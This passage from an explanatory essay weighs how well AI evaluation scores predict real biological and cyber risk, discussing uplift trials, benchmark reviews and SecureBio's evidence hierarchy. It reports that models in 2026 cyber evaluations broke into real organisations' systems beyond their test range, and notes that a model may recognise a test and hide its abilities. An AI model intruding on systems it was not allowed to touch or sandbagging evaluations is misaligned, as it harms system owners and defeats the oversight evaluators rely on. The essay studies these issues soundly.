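A study of computer-based work gave a different result. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and university researchers to compare non-experts who solved biology problems using AI models with non-experts who had only an internet search. The AI group did better on nearly all the tasks and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The best model working alone often did better still, so the participants weren't getting all they could from it. That study and Hong and colleagues' trial differ in their participants, tasks and models, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of AI on computer tasks did not carry over to laboratory work.

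For an inability argument, this evidence is mostly about false alarms. The models scored well on written tests, but their users gained less in the laboratory than those scores suggested. Nobody ran the trial with a model that had done badly on the tests, so we can't tell from it whether such a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants were beginners using mid-2025 models without specialised biology software.

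The trial was itself an analogue, and nobody can check how well success with its harmless virus predicts success with a dangerous one.

### From the test range to real systems

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that models undergoing cyber evaluations had entered the systems of real organisations. The evaluators had meant the models to practise on a *test range*, a set of computers built for the purpose. In these cases the skill the models showed on the range also worked on systems whose owners were trying to keep intruders out. Fortunately, biology has not produced evidence of this kind.

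This is stronger evidence than a good score on a more realistic test, because the final step involved no analogue. It weakens the argument that high scores on security challenges measure only puzzle-solving ability. A year earlier, Shanghai AI Lab had concluded that none of its 18 models crossed even its early warning line for cyber offence. Those were different models, so the incidents do not prove its tests wrong, but they show how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated.

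The incidents can't provide a success rate because failed attempts are seldom reported. Ten intrusions would be a 50% success rate if the models made 20 attempts, but 0.5% if they made 2,000. The incidents also don't establish that practice on test ranges created the skill, since the models may have learned it from ordinary programming.

Real incidents could, however, help to estimate how often harmless tests miss a dangerous ability. A model that has broken into a real organisation can evidently do the hazardous task, so a low score on an earlier harmless challenge would be a miss. If laboratories published those scores for every model involved, evaluators could count the misses. The count would probably be too low, because evaluators tend to give the most demanding security tests to models that have already done well on easier ones. A capable model that failed the early tests would therefore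 have had less chance to cause an incident.

### What biology scores say about biological risk

No comparable incident has linked biology scores to real harm, so specialists have to judge how informative the scores are. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They thought the most informative of the automatically marked tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best models had outscored them by mid-2025.

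Ho and Berg conclude that a model with poor scores probably adds little risk, but that good scores are "highly ambiguous". Written questions don't test manual skill or access to equipment, which sceptics regard as the main obstacles to an attack. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

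SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence from weakest to strongest as theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks. A test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large trial, and evaluators can repeat it for every new model. SecureBio argues that a low score can help rule out a danger if the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. SecureBio develops such tests, so it has a stake in their reputation, but it is open about their weaknesses, including that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do.

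Neither assessment gives a measured miss rate to support the claim that low scores are reassuring. The claim is most plausible for basic knowledge that an attacker would need and could not get elsewhere. It is weaker when the attacker has the relevant documents, because models trained on filtered data did well on difficult questions when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the right abstract. Even where it is plausible, the claim is of little use for leading models, because they no longer score low on most of these tests.

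Attention has therefore moved to what a high score means. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the tasks in its own benchmark, ABC-Bench, as a "narrow slice" of what an attacker would need. The tasks leave out many technical and logistical barriers.

SecureBio proposes to connect the cheap tests to the expensive trials by finding "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Researchers would study where AI helped or failed people in a trial, then find or write a test that captures the same strength or weakness. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA. If a newer model gives correct advice on a written version of the same problem, it would probably have helped those participants more. That inference needs several assumptions,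 above all that people would have followed the better advice and carried it out properly. The inference would also link the written test only to work with a harmless virus.
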